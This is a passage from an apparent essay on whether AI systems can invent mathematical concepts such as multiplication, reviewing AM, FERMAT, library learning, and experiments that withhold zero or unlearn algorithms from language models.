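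The model's resemblance to children is less certain. Without the penalty for recursion, it switched to the general program too early, roughly after learning "one". *Cognitive Primitives and Bayesian Number Word Learning* reports that the model goes through the same stages as children only when it is given very restricted sets of basic operations and word frequencies.

*Can statistical learning bootstrap the integers?* (Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield, 2013) also questions whether the model does what Carey described. Piantadosi and colleagues accept that the model differs from her account in one respect. The model changes programs when the data justify a more complex one, not because of an analogy between words and sets.

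The model does not answer Fodor's argument about expressive power, because its basic operations already included recursion. Das, Cheyette and colleagues make this objection to earlier models in general in *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend*. In their own model, the learner notices the analogy between the next counting word and one more object, and then invents a new type of symbol for numbers. But their model also relies on a general ability to define things recursively, and its learner had only 75 systems of representation to choose from for whole numbers.

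This is a serious limitation for a theory of where all concepts come from, but a minor one for multiplication, because people who can count and add can already repeat a step. The model of Piantadosi and colleagues shows that combining familiar operations can suddenly and broadly improve what a learner can do, and how a preference for short programs can help the learner choose among the endless combinations.

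### What a transformer can repeat

A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how often it can repeat a step while computing a single token, but it can go on repeating the step in a chain of thought. To find the total of six sevens, a model could write

1: 7, 2: 14, 3: 21, 4: 28, 5: 35, 6: 42

and stop when the count reaches 6. This carries out the recursive definition using only counting and addition. A model could have learned both from the accounts of people who had never thought of multiplying, so for this model, as for those people, multiplication would be a recombination. The length of text that the model can process limits the size of the numbers, but paper and patience limit people in the same way.

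The theorem about Presburger arithmetic concerns formulas that contain only addition and first-order logic. A transformer's layers also multiply numbers as they process activations, so the theorem does not show that a transformer needs to write anything. Multiplying activations does not give the model a concept of multiplication, because those numbers are not the 6 and 7 in the text. But the proofs about fixed-depth transformers show that a large and precise enough model with suitable weights could multiply the numbers in the text too.

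Fodor's argument therefore doesn't prevent a transformer from inventing multiplication. A 2013 blog post in his defence, *fodor on concepts*, reduces the argument to the principle "no induction without a hypothesis space". For a neural network, that space is every possible setting of its weights, and with some of those settings the network can multiply. The difficulty is finding them, as it was for the small transformers that failed to learn four-digit multiplication.

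Training on language might help with the search. *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) tested whether language models could extend arithmetic to zero. It draws on the hypothesis that language lets children express informal ideas before they have the exact concepts. A language model could similarly use "six bags of seven" as a placeholder for multiplication. But if the model turned the phrase into a general operation while writing, the operation would exist only in that text, because the model's weights do not change as it writes. It would be lost unless someone saved the text for the model to read again or trained the model on it.

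### What a claim of invention must show

If a model's training text contained no multiplication, anyone who claims that the model invented it should show that the model found the operation, that the operation is general, that the model can reuse it, and that the model had a reason to single it out.

To count as multiplication, an operation must allow both numbers to vary. Doubling, tripling and so on up to a fixed limit are only abbreviations for sums, and can be defined in Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but not multiplication. A correct total for six bags of seven is weak evidence, because the model may have added six sevens. Stronger evidence would be a rule, in the model's text or its activations, in which one number determines how many times to add the other.

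The rule has to be general enough to extend beyond the cases that suggested it, because a list of answers, or an operation that keeps only the last two digits of the product, could agree with multiplication on all of those cases. Even a model that knows every product up to 99 × 99 may have only a table. A model that states the correct rule still has a general concept if it makes a mistake in calculating 4,817 × 362.

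**Reuse.** The model should be able to apply the operation to different subjects, such as rows of trees and days of wages, and to build on it, for example by defining squares. It would be impressive if the model noticed that six sevens equal seven sixes. The recursive definition treats the two numbers differently, so the equality is not obvious and needs its own proof.

**A reason for singling it out.** The system should have a reason to single out "add m, n times" from the many other operations it could build from counting and addition, such as "add m + 1, n times" and "add m, n + n times". A program that generates every combination will eventually produce multiplication, but if a researcher has to look through thousands of operations to find it, the researcher has done part of the inventing. This condition is therefore important for judging AM and FERMAT, two programs that reached multiplication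 by searching through definitions. A system might keep an operation because it shortens many descriptions, applies to many subjects or obeys simple laws. Next-token prediction may not supply such a reason, since a model can predict the total of several sevens equally well by adding them one at a time. A preference for short programs could supply one if repeated sums were common enough.

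## Programs that reached multiplication by searching through definitions

Two computer programs, written almost fifty years apart, reached multiplication from simpler concepts without predicting text. Each began with a few definitions, combined and altered them to make new ones, and used some measure of how interesting a concept was to decide what to develop next. Researchers call this automated theory formation.

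### From equality to numbers

The first of these programs was AM, which Douglas Lenat wrote for a doctoral thesis at Stanford. It started with 115 simple concepts, such as sets, union, deletion and equality, but not numbers (Lenat, 1976, *AM*). Each concept was a record with about 25 slots for things like its definition, examples and worth, and most of the slots started empty.

AM also had about 250 rules of thumb, which Lenat called heuristics. Some proposed tasks, such as finding examples of a concept. Others created new concepts or rated how interesting a concept was. According to one rule, if an operation is interesting, its inverse may be too. AM kept the proposed tasks on a list called the agenda, ranked them by the strength of the reasons for doing them, and repeatedly carried out the one at the top.

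AM reached the concept of number by starting from equality. *Traces of AM in Action* (1976), an appendix to the thesis, explains that AM tested random pairs from about 100 sets, lists and other structures for equality, and only about 1% were equal. When so few pairs pass a test, one of AM's rules proposes a looser version of it.

AM's definition of equality was a short recursive program in Lisp, the programming language Lenat used. To compare two lists, it checked whether their first elements were equal and whether the rest of the lists were equal. AM deleted the first of these checks. The shortened program moves along both lists and returns "true" if they end together, so it tests whether they have the same length. About 10% of random pairs passed the new test.

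AM then looked for a standard form that would be identical for any two structures of the same length. It found by experiment that neither the order of the elements nor the elements themselves mattered, but that repeated elements had to count separately. The standard form was therefore a "bag", an unordered collection that can contain repeats, with every element replaced by the letter T. For example, the list (a, b, c) became (T T T). Lenat named these bags "Numbers". Merging two of them is addition, so (T T T) and (T T) make (T T T T T).

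### Four routes to multiplication

AM reached multiplication in four different ways:

- It replaced every element of one bag with a copy of another bag and merged the copies. With bags of three and two, this gives three copies of (T T), or six Ts.
- It repeated addition. The starting concepts included an operation called Repeat, and AM applied a version of it to addition.
- It counted the pairs that can be formed by taking one element from each of two sets. Sets of three and two elements give six pairs.
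- It counted subsets. A set of three elements has 8 subsets and a set of two has 4. If the two sets have nothing in common, their union has 32 subsets, which is 8 × 4.

These definitions look very different, but AM found that they gave the same results on examples. Lenat reports that this unexpected agreement led AM to give multiplication a high worth. The agreement thus provided a basis for singling out multiplication from the other operations AM could build.

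AM also used multiplication to form other concepts. *Results* (1976), another chapter of the thesis, lists the tasks in AM's best run. AM multiplied numbers by themselves to get squares, and repeated the multiplication to get powers. It inverted multiplication to find the ways to write a number as a product, such as 2 × 6, 3 × 4 and 2 × 2 × 3 for 12, and derived the number's divisors from these. It then grouped numbers by how many divisors they had. Only 1 had a single divisor. The numbers with exactly two were the primes, and those with exactly three, such as 9 and 25, were all perfect squares.

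From there, AM generated conjectures, which it had no means of proving. One was that every whole number above 1 can be written as a product of primes in only one way, which is true and has been known for centuries. Another was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

This is a strong result by the standards for a claim of invention. AM found an operation on two variable numbers, defined it for every case, built other concepts on it and had a basis for rating it as valuable. But how much credit AM deserves depends on what Lenat had built into it.

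### What Lenat supplied

Repeat was one of the starting concepts, so AM could define multiplication as soon as it had addition. It still needed a way to choose among the huge number of possible definitions, and the rules of thumb provided one.

*Results* describes experiments that tested how much that guidance mattered. When Lenat made AM pick at random from the top 20 tasks on its agenda, each major discovery took about three times as long. AM was at least a hundred times slower when it never discarded a task, picked at random from the whole agenda and started with every concept rated equally.

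The starting concepts mattered just as much. When Lenat removed equality, AM never reached numbers and instead derived boring facts about different kinds of lists and sets. When he added an operation that forms all pairs from two sets, AM found multiplication by that route first and spent longer exploring it. Lenat concluded that AM might be able to progress along only one or two main lines.

The rules may have contained some of the answer. Lenat suggests collecting such rules by working backwards from known discoveries. For example, a rule about extreme cases can explain the discovery of primes (numbers with as few divisors as possible), and the rule about inverses can explain the discovery of divisors. A program that applies these rules is likely to repeat those discoveries. *Results* adds that Lenat wrote some of the rules to correct specific problems, which makes it harder to know how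 AM would have done with rules chosen by someone who had never heard of multiplication.

A user also helped during the runs. In the best run, the user renamed concepts and supplied efficient procedures for finding square roots, factors and divisors.

### The critics and Lisp

Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, used Lenat's program to illustrate a general problem in artificial intelligence. Researchers were building impressive programs without always clearly stating the theory behind them, which gave others little to build on. Ritchie and Hanna found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure" despite its performance.

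After reimplementing parts of AM, Haase (1987) made a more specific criticism in *Discovery Systems*. The procedure that found a standard form for lists of equal length was supposed to be general, but AM used it only once, to get from bags to numbers. The procedure could recognise only a few simple changes to lists, such as reordering or deleting elements, and could do nothing further with the concept it had produced. Haase also argued that AM had produced a particular kind of bag. Lenat supplied the link between (T T T) and the number three, as something all collections of three share, when he chose the name "Numbers".

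This second objection is weaker for multiplication than for numbers. AM's operation gives the right count for any two bags, whatever anyone calls them, and AM used it to define factors and primes without needing the name. The name matters more to readers, who might not have recognised bags of Ts as numbers without it.

Lenat tried to extend AM's method to the rules of thumb, so that a program could discover better ones, but it mostly produced useless rules. This led him to conclude, in *EURISKO*, that AM had really been a program for modifying pieces of Lisp code. Because Lisp is closely related to mathematics, small changes to the code for a useful mathematical concept often gave another useful concept. Lisp had no such relationship to rules of thumb.

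For example, the definition of equality ended with two checks, and AM tried deleting each of them. Deleting the first gave a test of length. Deleting the second gave a test that depended on how deeply the first elements of two lists were nested, and *Traces of AM in Action* points out that this could also have served as a basis for numbers. AM did not pursue it because most of its lists had only one level. Both deletions therefore led to something mathematically meaningful, which would be very unlikely in a less suitable language.

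*Results* reports that AM started with 115 concepts and ended with about 185 new ones. Of these, Lenat estimated that 25 were real successes, 100 were acceptable and 60 were worthless.

Lenat and Brown wrote in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, published in the same journal issue as Ritchie and Hanna's criticism, that these insights raised the question of where the meaning of a machine's discoveries lies. If Lisp's designers had made mathematical concepts easy to reach by small edits, they deserve some of the credit for AM's discoveries. But mathematicians also rely on notation that earlier mathematicians designed, so this reduces AM's credit without removing it.

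AM's progress also stopped. It performed worse the further it moved from its starting concepts. Lenat attributed this to a lack of rules suited to the new concepts, because people usually learn which rules work in a field only after working in it.

### FERMAT

AM's successor HR replaced much of this machinery with a small set of production rules, which are general operations that turn existing concepts into new ones. In *Automatic Concept Formation in Pure Mathematics*, Colton (1999) reports that HR built theories from only the axioms of finite algebras. It scored how interesting each concept was, developed the highest-scoring ones first, and used other programs to prove or refute its conjectures.

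*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) generalises HR into an environment called FERMAT. The paper describes theory formation as a sequence of states and actions. Each state is a network of all the definitions, conjectures and theorems found so far, with links showing how each was made. Each action adds a definition or a conjecture, or tries to settle a conjecture with an automatic prover. FERMAT has nine rules for making definitions and four for making conjectures.

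One of the nine, Map Iterate, repeats a function. Given a function F of one number, it defines a new function that applies F to x a total of n times. If F is the successor function, which adds 1, the new function is x + n. Given a function F of two numbers and a starting value v, the rule defines

G(x, 0) = v

G(x, n + 1) = F(G(x, n), x).

If F is addition and v is 0, these are the two equations that define multiplication as repeated addition. A system that starts with zero, the successor function and equality can therefore reach multiplication by applying Map Iterate twice. Another rule sets the two inputs of multiplication equal, which gives squares. The rule Exists turns "x times z is y" into "there is a number z such that x times z is y", which means that x divides y.

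Because multiplication is so close, the main difficulty is choosing what to do next. Map Iterate and the other rules apply to many combinations of concepts, and most of the results are pointless. FERMAT therefore uses an interestingness measure, a short program that gives every concept a score. At each step, FERMAT picks a few existing definitions, favouring those with high scores, and samples some of the actions that use them. It tries these actions, scores the concept each would produce, and chooses one, again favouring high scores.

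Tsoukalas and colleagues compared several ways to obtain such a measure. They took some measures from HR, including one that ranks concepts higher if they are built in fewer steps. They also asked GPT-4o to write 64 measures without feedback. Finally, they used an evolutionary method called FunSearch, in which a smaller language model repeatedly reads some of the most successful measures so far and writes a new one. Each new measure guides FERMAT through a set of runs, and its score is the number of known mathematical items that these runs find.

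Those items came from a list of 180 definitions, theorems and conjectures, most of them from an introductory textbook on number theory. A run earned one point for each item it found. The table shows the average score per one-minute run from two starting points, the second of which already included addition, multiplication and divisibility.

| How FERMAT chose its actions | From zero, successor and equality | From basic arithmetic |
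|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.68 | 4.44 |
| Preferring concepts with fewer steps | 8.23 | 8.55 |
| GPT-4o's measures, on average | 5.26 | 6.46 |
| Best measures from FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 |
| Best measures from EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 |

EvoAbstract is the researchers' own version of FunSearch. Every few rounds, a language model also looks for useful pieces of code in the successful measures and stores them for later measures to use.

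From the first starting point, runs with evolved measures reached addition, multiplication, divisibility and the function that counts a number's divisors. From basic arithmetic, they also reached powers and primes. GPT-4o's first measures did little better than chance. Tsoukalas and colleagues explain that these tended to reward complexity and connections, so the runs produced increasingly convoluted concepts. Feedback from many runs therefore mattered more than what the language model had already learned about mathematics.

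At the first starting point, a simple rule that preferred concepts with fewer steps found 8.23 items, only two fewer than the best evolved measures, and results varied a good deal between runs. It is also unclear how many different ideas ten items represent, because the researchers deliberately listed some concepts more than once, under different definitions. For example, a number is even if 2 divides it, or if it is double some number.

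### The taste for familiar mathematics

The reward makes it hard to interpret FERMAT as a test of invention. Tsoukalas and colleagues chose the 180 items in advance, ensured that the production rules could reach all of them, and used the same list to evolve the measures and to evaluate them. Evolution therefore favoured measures that lead towards textbook mathematics. Finding a valuable concept that wasn't on the list would not have increased a run's reward.

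However, the best measure that EvoAbstract found from the first starting point combines features that are not specific to multiplication, such as how many steps it took to build a concept, how many other concepts depend on it, and how many examples and counterexamples it has. The list rewarded a general preference for certain kinds of concepts, and this preference happens to lead to multiplication. Lenat's rules led there in much the same way, but EvoAbstract found its preference by automatic search.

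| | AM | FERMAT, from the first starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Starting concepts | 115, including sets and equality | Zero, successor and equality |
| Means of repetition | Repeat | Map Iterate |
| Source of its taste | About 250 rules written by Lenat | Programs evolved to find items on a list of 180 |
| What it reached | Numbers, addition, multiplication and primes | Addition, multiplication, divisibility and the number of divisors |

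People built repetition into both programs, so the programs could reach multiplication by recombining what they had been given. This supports the view that inventing multiplication doesn't require a mysterious leap. It is weaker evidence that a system could invent multiplication without relying on someone else's judgment of what matters.

FERMAT's runs also had trouble going further. Even good measures scored equality too highly, which led to many redundant or empty statements. Much of the later theory depends on primality, but by the time a run found it, the network of concepts was usually so large that the search rarely chose useful actions involving it. Multiplication is close to the starting concepts in both programs, and neither program was shown to keep making discoveries at the same rate further from them.

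### Definitions that shorten other programs

A system can also judge a new concept by how much it shortens the rest of its code, as in library learning. This requires neither a list of known mathematics nor hand-written rules about what is interesting. EvoAbstract uses a loose version of this method, because a language model decides which pieces of code look reusable.

DreamCoder, a program by Kevin Ellis and colleagues, uses a stricter version. It alternates between writing programs that solve a set of tasks and looking for fragments those programs share. It adds a fragment to its library as a new function if doing so makes the library and the rewritten programs shorter in total. Later programs can use the new function as a single step, so the search can find solutions that were previously too long to reach. DreamCoder also trains a neural network to guide the search.

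Suppose such a system has a function called *repeat*, and its tasks involve working out what people owe for several items at the same price. Its program for six items at 7 each might be *repeat add 7 6 0*, which has five symbols and means "add 7 six times, starting from 0". With a function for multiplication, the program would be *times 7 6*, which has three. The definition, *times m n = repeat add m n 0*, has nine symbols, counting the equals sign. Using it shortens each such program by two symbols, so the system should add multiplication to its library after the fifth program, when the ten symbols saved exceed the nine in the definition.

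The same calculation explains why the system would choose multiplication over other operations. "Add m + 1, n times" is about as easy to define, but a system that never needs it would add a definition and save nothing. Multiplication is worth defining because problems about bills, rows of trees and days of wages all have the same structure. The choice therefore depends on the tasks, which people usually select. If the system only had to add two different numbers, multiplication would not be worth defining.

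A library-learning system still needs *repeat* to reach multiplication. Without it, the system could shorten 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 only by naming fragments such as x + x, so it would learn doubling and tripling but not multiplication.

Next-token prediction is also a form of compression, but its loss does not count the bits needed to describe the model. Library learning also counts the size of its definitions, so it can favour a definition that does not improve any prediction. Weight decay, which helped Nanda and colleagues' network to grok, is a rough substitute for counting the size of the model. But it favours whatever needs smaller weights, which may not be an operation the network can reuse elsewhere.

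## Withholding a concept and testing whether a language model finds it

To test whether a language model can find a concept by itself, researchers must first remove the concept. They have done this for the number zero by filtering the training data, and for well-known algorithms by suppressing them in trained models.

### Arithmetic without zero

Zeng and colleagues trained transformers on addition and subtraction problems with two to four single-digit numbers, such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. They used 10,000 problems without the number 0 for training, and reserved every problem with 0 as an input or answer for the test. The digit 0 still appeared in training at the end of answers such as 10 and 20, and made up 2.5% of the tokens the networks learned to predict.

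Most of the networks had 124 million parameters, the size of GPT-2. Some of these first trained on web text, which normally contains plenty of arithmetic. The researchers therefore made a filtered version by turning numerals below a million into words and discarding documents that still contained symbols such as "+" or "=", which left 45% of the documents. They kept common date and time formats, so a few digits remained.

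None of the networks learned to handle zero. They became accurate on new problems without zero but did not improve on problems containing it, even after 50,000 training steps. Pretraining did not change this result, whether or not the researchers had filtered the text.

The networks did much better when the researchers added problems with zero to the training set. With 64 such problems, the network pretrained on filtered text got more than 60% of the test problems right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. On average, pretrained networks needed 48.5% fewer of these examples to do as well as networks without pretraining. This is good evidence that training on language helps a network learn about a new number, but each added example included the correct answer, so the network did not have to discover how zero works.

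Zeng and colleagues also withheld each of the other digits in turn. The networks did best when the missing digit was 4, 5 or 6, and worst when it was 0, 9 or 1. In base 8, the hardest digits were 0, 7 and 1. Zeng and colleagues write in their introduction that other digits cause no such trouble, but their results for 9 contradict this. As one possible explanation, they suggest that networks can interpolate but not extrapolate. A missing 5 has close neighbours on both sides, while 0 and 9 are at the ends of the range.

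### Was zero really missing?

The training problems give strong hints about zero. They include 3 − 2 = 1 and 3 − 4 = −1, which leave a gap for the answer to 3 − 3. They can also include 3 − 3 + 4 = 4, which shows that adding 4 to 3 − 3 gives 4, because the filter checked only the numbers in a problem and its final answer. In 9 + 1 = 10, 9 + 2 = 11 and 9 + 3 = 12, the last digit goes from 0 to 1 to 2. A careful learner could conclude that 0 is the number before 1, and therefore the missing answer.

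But the training problems never use 0 as a number by itself, so they don't determine what 0 means on its own. A network that treats 0 + 9 as 5 + 9 can have the same training loss as one that treats it correctly. A learner might also leave the answer to 3 − 3 blank, which is a sensible way to represent zero, but the test would count it as wrong.

The errors in one run suggest that the symbol 0 was a large part of the problem. When the correct answer was 0, 59% of the wrong answers were −1 and 12% were 1. When 0 appeared in the question, most of the wrong answers were what the network would have got by treating 0 as 3, 4 or 5. The network came close to the right value for 3 − 3 but did not connect that value with the symbol 0.

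Zeng and colleagues also tested two billion-parameter models, Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1B. Because both had already trained on text containing arithmetic, the researchers gave them new tokens for all the digits and symbols. These models did no better than the smaller ones, even though their pretraining text contained plenty about zero. Failing this test therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the concept of zero, since it may know the concept but not work out that an unfamiliar token stands for it. The failure on nine supports the same conclusion, because nobody would call it an inability to invent nine.

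The experiment is a fair test of whether small networks can extend a number system to a symbol they have rarely encountered. It is weaker evidence on whether a learner can acquire more powerful concepts, which Fodor thought impossible, though Zeng and colleagues frame it as a test of that. The networks also had to answer immediately, whereas a model with a chain of thought could write 3 − 1 = 2 and 3 − 2 = 1 before trying 3 − 3, and could use the pattern. Zeng and colleagues leave chains of thought and larger models to future work.

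### Suppressing an algorithm

Training a large model from scratch without a concept is expensive. It is cheaper to use unlearning, which trains a finished model further to suppress a chosen piece of knowledge. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, used unlearning to test whether language models could recover textbook algorithms. These included Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others and Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest routes through a network.

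For each algorithm, they trained a model with reinforcement learning to answer questions about it without revealing any knowledge of it. They then gave the model a programming problem that the algorithm solves, with a running-time limit that ruled out the usual slower methods. The model could run code and try again, and after each failed submission it received its own written diagnosis of what went wrong. The first version of the study covered ten algorithms, with 128 attempts per algorithm at each hint level. The table shows the average success rates.

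| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 21.8% | 48.5% | 80.9% |
| Ministral-3-14B-Reasoning | 3.9% | 15.6% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.2% | 9.2% | 30.6% |

Success rates varied widely between algorithms. Without a hint, Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded in 65% of its attempts at Euclid's algorithm and 23% of its attempts at Dijkstra's, but never found five of the ten algorithms. None of the three models found KMP, Manacher's or Strassen's algorithm without a hint. A revised version of the study covers 20 algorithms and models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Some of the added algorithms are harder than the rated ones in the first version.

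Only the attempts without hints provide much evidence about invention. The "general" hint for Dijkstra's algorithm is to keep selecting the unvisited point that seems closest to the start and use it to update the distances to its neighbours, which is the algorithm's central idea. Even the problem description can reveal part of the method. For Strassen's algorithm, which multiplies large grids of numbers, the description specifies a running time that grows as n to the power log₂ 7. Someone who knows how such running times arise could infer that the method splits each grid into quarters and uses seven smaller multiplications instead of the usual eight.

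### Knowledge left behind and ability damaged

Unlearning that leaves some of the knowledge in place can make a model look inventive. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) took a model that had a certain skill and trained it to give almost the same outputs as a model that had never learned it. When they taught both models the skill, the model that once had it relearned it much faster than the other learned it, so it had kept something that its outputs did not show. They came closer to removing the skill completely by training a new network to imitate the outputs of an unlearned one.

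Zhao and colleagues tried a milder version of this remedy on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and the model could still recover the same algorithms. But they replaced only a tenth of each weight with random noise before retraining, so much of the original network probably survived, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out leftover knowledge. The model also kept related algorithms. Prim's algorithm, which finds the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the points in a network, has nearly the same structure as Dijkstra's, so a model that has lost only one can adapt the other.

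The opposite error is to damage abilities the model needs for invention. General tests showed moderate losses. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average score on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 81.3% to 77.0%, and Ministral's fell from 85.0% to 75.0%. The damage could be greater on problems close to the suppressed algorithm, and these tests would not detect this.

The unlearning procedure gives a reason to expect such damage. In the revised study, the model earned no reward if it correctly stated the core mechanism of Dijkstra's algorithm, even as "a fresh derivation", so the training discouraged it from working out the algorithm as well as from remembering it. In one attempt at Dijkstra's algorithm, the model repeatedly submitted a slower method and finally suggested that the stated time limit might be a mistake.

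A model may also fail for reasons unrelated to unlearning. Without hints, the unaltered Qwen3-4B-Thinking failed all 128 attempts at Strassen's problem, so the same result after unlearning is not evidence about its ability to invent. Before unlearning, it always solved the problem for KMP, an algorithm for searching text, but it never did afterwards in the first study.

Zhao and colleagues also tested unchanged models, blocking only the tokens that begin the names of relevant algorithms. The models could still describe a method but could not write a name such as "Dijkstra".

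| Model | Average success, unchanged | Average success, names blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% | 57.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 93.8% | 75.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.6% | 77.8% |

Some of the drops were much larger. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's success rate for Manacher's algorithm, which finds the longest palindrome in a text, fell from 94.5% to 18.0%. For Pollard's rho algorithm, which finds factors of large numbers, it fell from 75.0% to zero. Blocking tokens also interfered slightly with ordinary reasoning, but it lowered scores on the competition mathematics problems by an average of only 6 points across the four models, which is too little to explain such large drops. The models seem to use an algorithm's name to retrieve other information about it, so a model that fails after unlearning may still contain that information but be unable to retrieve it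 in the usual way.

### Removing the terminology

Researchers can also word a question to conceal a discovery, without changing the model. An early abstract of *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, describes restating landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms, to test whether a model can reconstruct the ideas. For the full paper (2025), they used 1,214 machine-learning papers submitted to a 2025 conference, after the models' training data ended. A language model rewrote each abstract as a problem statement that left out the solution. Other models then proposed solutions and revised them in response to criticism.

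A language model judge rated more than 70% of the proposals as both feasible and complete, but fewer than 19% matched the published solution. In a separate test, 20 researchers compared models' proposals with published solutions without knowing which was which. When they judged one to be the better solution to the problem, they chose the model's proposal 73.5% of the time.

Mishra and colleagues take the low rate of matches as evidence that the models solve problems rather than just recall answers. But a proposal that differs from one paper may still be a standard method from many others. The models did badly when the solution required an analogy with a different field, which fits the possibility that they were reusing standard methods. Nobody built the proposed systems, so the ratings show only that the proposals looked convincing. The study is useful evidence about applying known methods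 to new problems, but it didn't withhold any of the concepts the models needed.

### What a test of multiplication would have to remove

No published experiment appears to have withheld multiplication from a language model and tested whether the model could invent it. In the closest experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters on addition and subtraction, leaving out the multiplication and division problems that a comparison model received. However, both models also trained on educational web pages, which the researchers did not filter for multiplication. The researchers then taught the first model to multiply and divide and measured how quickly it learned, so they weren't testing whether it could invent multiplication.

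A clean test would need a model trained from scratch on text without multiplication. Deleting times tables and the word "multiply" would not be enough, because many other kinds of text contain the operation or something that could be used to define it.

| Text to remove | Reason |
|---|---|
| Times tables, "×", "product", and multiplication in computer code | They state the operation directly. |
| Areas, volumes and square numbers | Squares and addition are enough to define multiplication. |
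| Division, fractions, factors and prime numbers | Divisibility and addition are also enough. |
| Speeds, daily wages, prices per kilo, percentages and interest | One number determines how much of another to count. |
| "Twice", "double", "three times as many" | Each multiplies by a fixed number, but together they suggest a general operation. |

Some of these words also have uses that don't involve multiplication. "She knocked three times" describes a repeated action, while "three times as many" describes a product. The training text should keep the first kind of sentence, since the definition of multiplication depends on repetition. A filter would therefore have to sort sentences by meaning.

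Number words and numerals are another difficulty. "Three hundred" means three hundreds, and the 4 in 47 stands for four tens. Like the powers of 2, place value is probably not enough to define multiplication, but it is a strong hint. Researchers could remove this hint by writing small numbers as tally marks, but this would make ordinary prose very strange.

The text should also keep some situations where multiplication would be useful, such as six bags that each hold seven apples, so that singling out the operation would help the model predict the text. The totals could be written as sums, such as 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 = 42, which would give the model examples of repeated addition without a name or symbol for multiplication.

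Small filtering mistakes could matter. If a filter missed one document in a million, a collection of a billion would still contain a thousand documents about multiplication. Zeng and colleagues' network made substantial progress with the number zero after only 64 short examples.

Even perfect filtering may not remove every part of a skill. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained networks on chess games in which neither player ever gives check, an attack on the king that the opponent must answer immediately. At the first check in a new game, these networks ranked the move the player made above all other legal replies 65% to 68% of the time, compared with 68% to 71% for networks trained on ordinary games. The networks trained without checks had still learned most of what makes a good reply, but they were weak at recognising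 which moves were legal. Another network, which never had to predict replies to check during training, gave about half of its probability to moves that ignored the attack.

When Marosi and Antal restored the missing training signal, such networks learned to answer checks with less than 1% of the data that untrained networks needed, or 3% to 8% counting a short warm-up. They needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn a scrambled version of the rule as to learn the real one, though both were equally hard to learn from scratch. Fast learning therefore may not show that multiplication has leaked into the training text, because a model might learn multiplication quickly from knowing about addition and equal groups, even if the filter worked perfectly.

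### Testing and judging the model

The question must not reveal the operation. Asking the model to invent a rule that combines the number of bags with the number of apples in each would reveal much of the answer. A better task would make repeated addition inconvenient. For example, the model might have to find the total number of coins in 347 bags of 268, with too little space to write 346 additions. Since 347 = 256 + 64 + 16 + 8 + 2 + 1, the Egyptian method of repeated doubling would take only 13 additions, eight to double up to 256 bags and five to combine the six totals. To find that method, the model would have to treat the number of bags as a quantity it can break up and calculate with.

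The model should be able to write out its reasoning and make many separate attempts. Zhao and colleagues found that a model soon stopped producing new algorithms when it kept revising one attempt, and they suggest that starting again may leave more room to find them. Researchers would also have to read the successful solutions. One program in the revised study looked for the most common item in a list by checking 64 pseudo-randomly chosen positions. It passed all the tests but could fail on other lists. Likewise, a model might get the right total for 347 bags without finding a general rule. If it did state a rule, the researchers could save it and test in a new session whether the model applies it to wages or rows of trees.

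If a model failed to find multiplication after the concept was withheld from its training text, the failure would be hard to interpret without a comparison model trained on the same text plus a few clear explanations of multiplication. If the comparison model also could not use multiplication to solve the problem, the task would be too hard to test invention. If only the comparison model succeeded, the missing concept would be a much more likely explanation for the first model's failure.

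The people who design the training should also not know which discovery the test will withhold, or they might build in something that leads to it. *The Einstein Test*, a proposal for testing AI on past breakthroughs, has developers submit their system and training procedure before a committee chooses which breakthrough to test.

A small version would be affordable, since Zeng and colleagues pretrained each of their models in about two days on two graphics processors. But models of that size are poor at reasoning in general, so their failure would be weak evidence that larger ones would fail too. Training a large model on filtered text would cost far more, and removing multiplication might leave too little text to train it on. For more recent discoveries, researchers can avoid filtering sentence by sentence by using only text written before the discovery. This wouldn't work for multiplication,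 because almost all surviving text dates from after people learned to multiply.

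## Models trained only on old text, and the relativity test

Demis Hassabis, the founder of the lab that became Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of this kind. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. According to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026), Hassabis means it as a test for artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

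General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, in which matter and energy curve space and time, and a falling body follows the straightest path available. In Newton's theory, the sun pulls on the planets with a force that acts instantly across empty space. The two theories make almost the same predictions when gravity is weak and bodies move slowly, but the differences can be calculated precisely enough to grade a model's answer. In 1911, Einstein calculated that the sun should bend passing starlight by 0.83 seconds of arc. The finished theory gives about 1.7, so a model that had found only part of the theory might predict about half the correct value.

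### Telling a modern model to forget

Telling a current model to answer as if it were 1911 would take much less compute than training one only on old text. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested whether such prompts make a model ignore three types of information from after a chosen date, and found both potential and limitations. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) describes a prompting method that reduces leaks of later knowledge but cannot guarantee that the model has forgotten it.

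*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) notes that prompts are especially unreliable when the later knowledge is only causally related to the question. For example, a model might never mention the First World War but still advise an investor in 1911 to buy shares in arms manufacturers. Similarly, it could never mention relativity but still suggest trying curved geometry.

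Unlearning has a similar weakness, because some of the suppressed knowledge can survive. A model trained from scratch on old text has no such knowledge to suppress, provided the text really is old.

### Zahavy's argument

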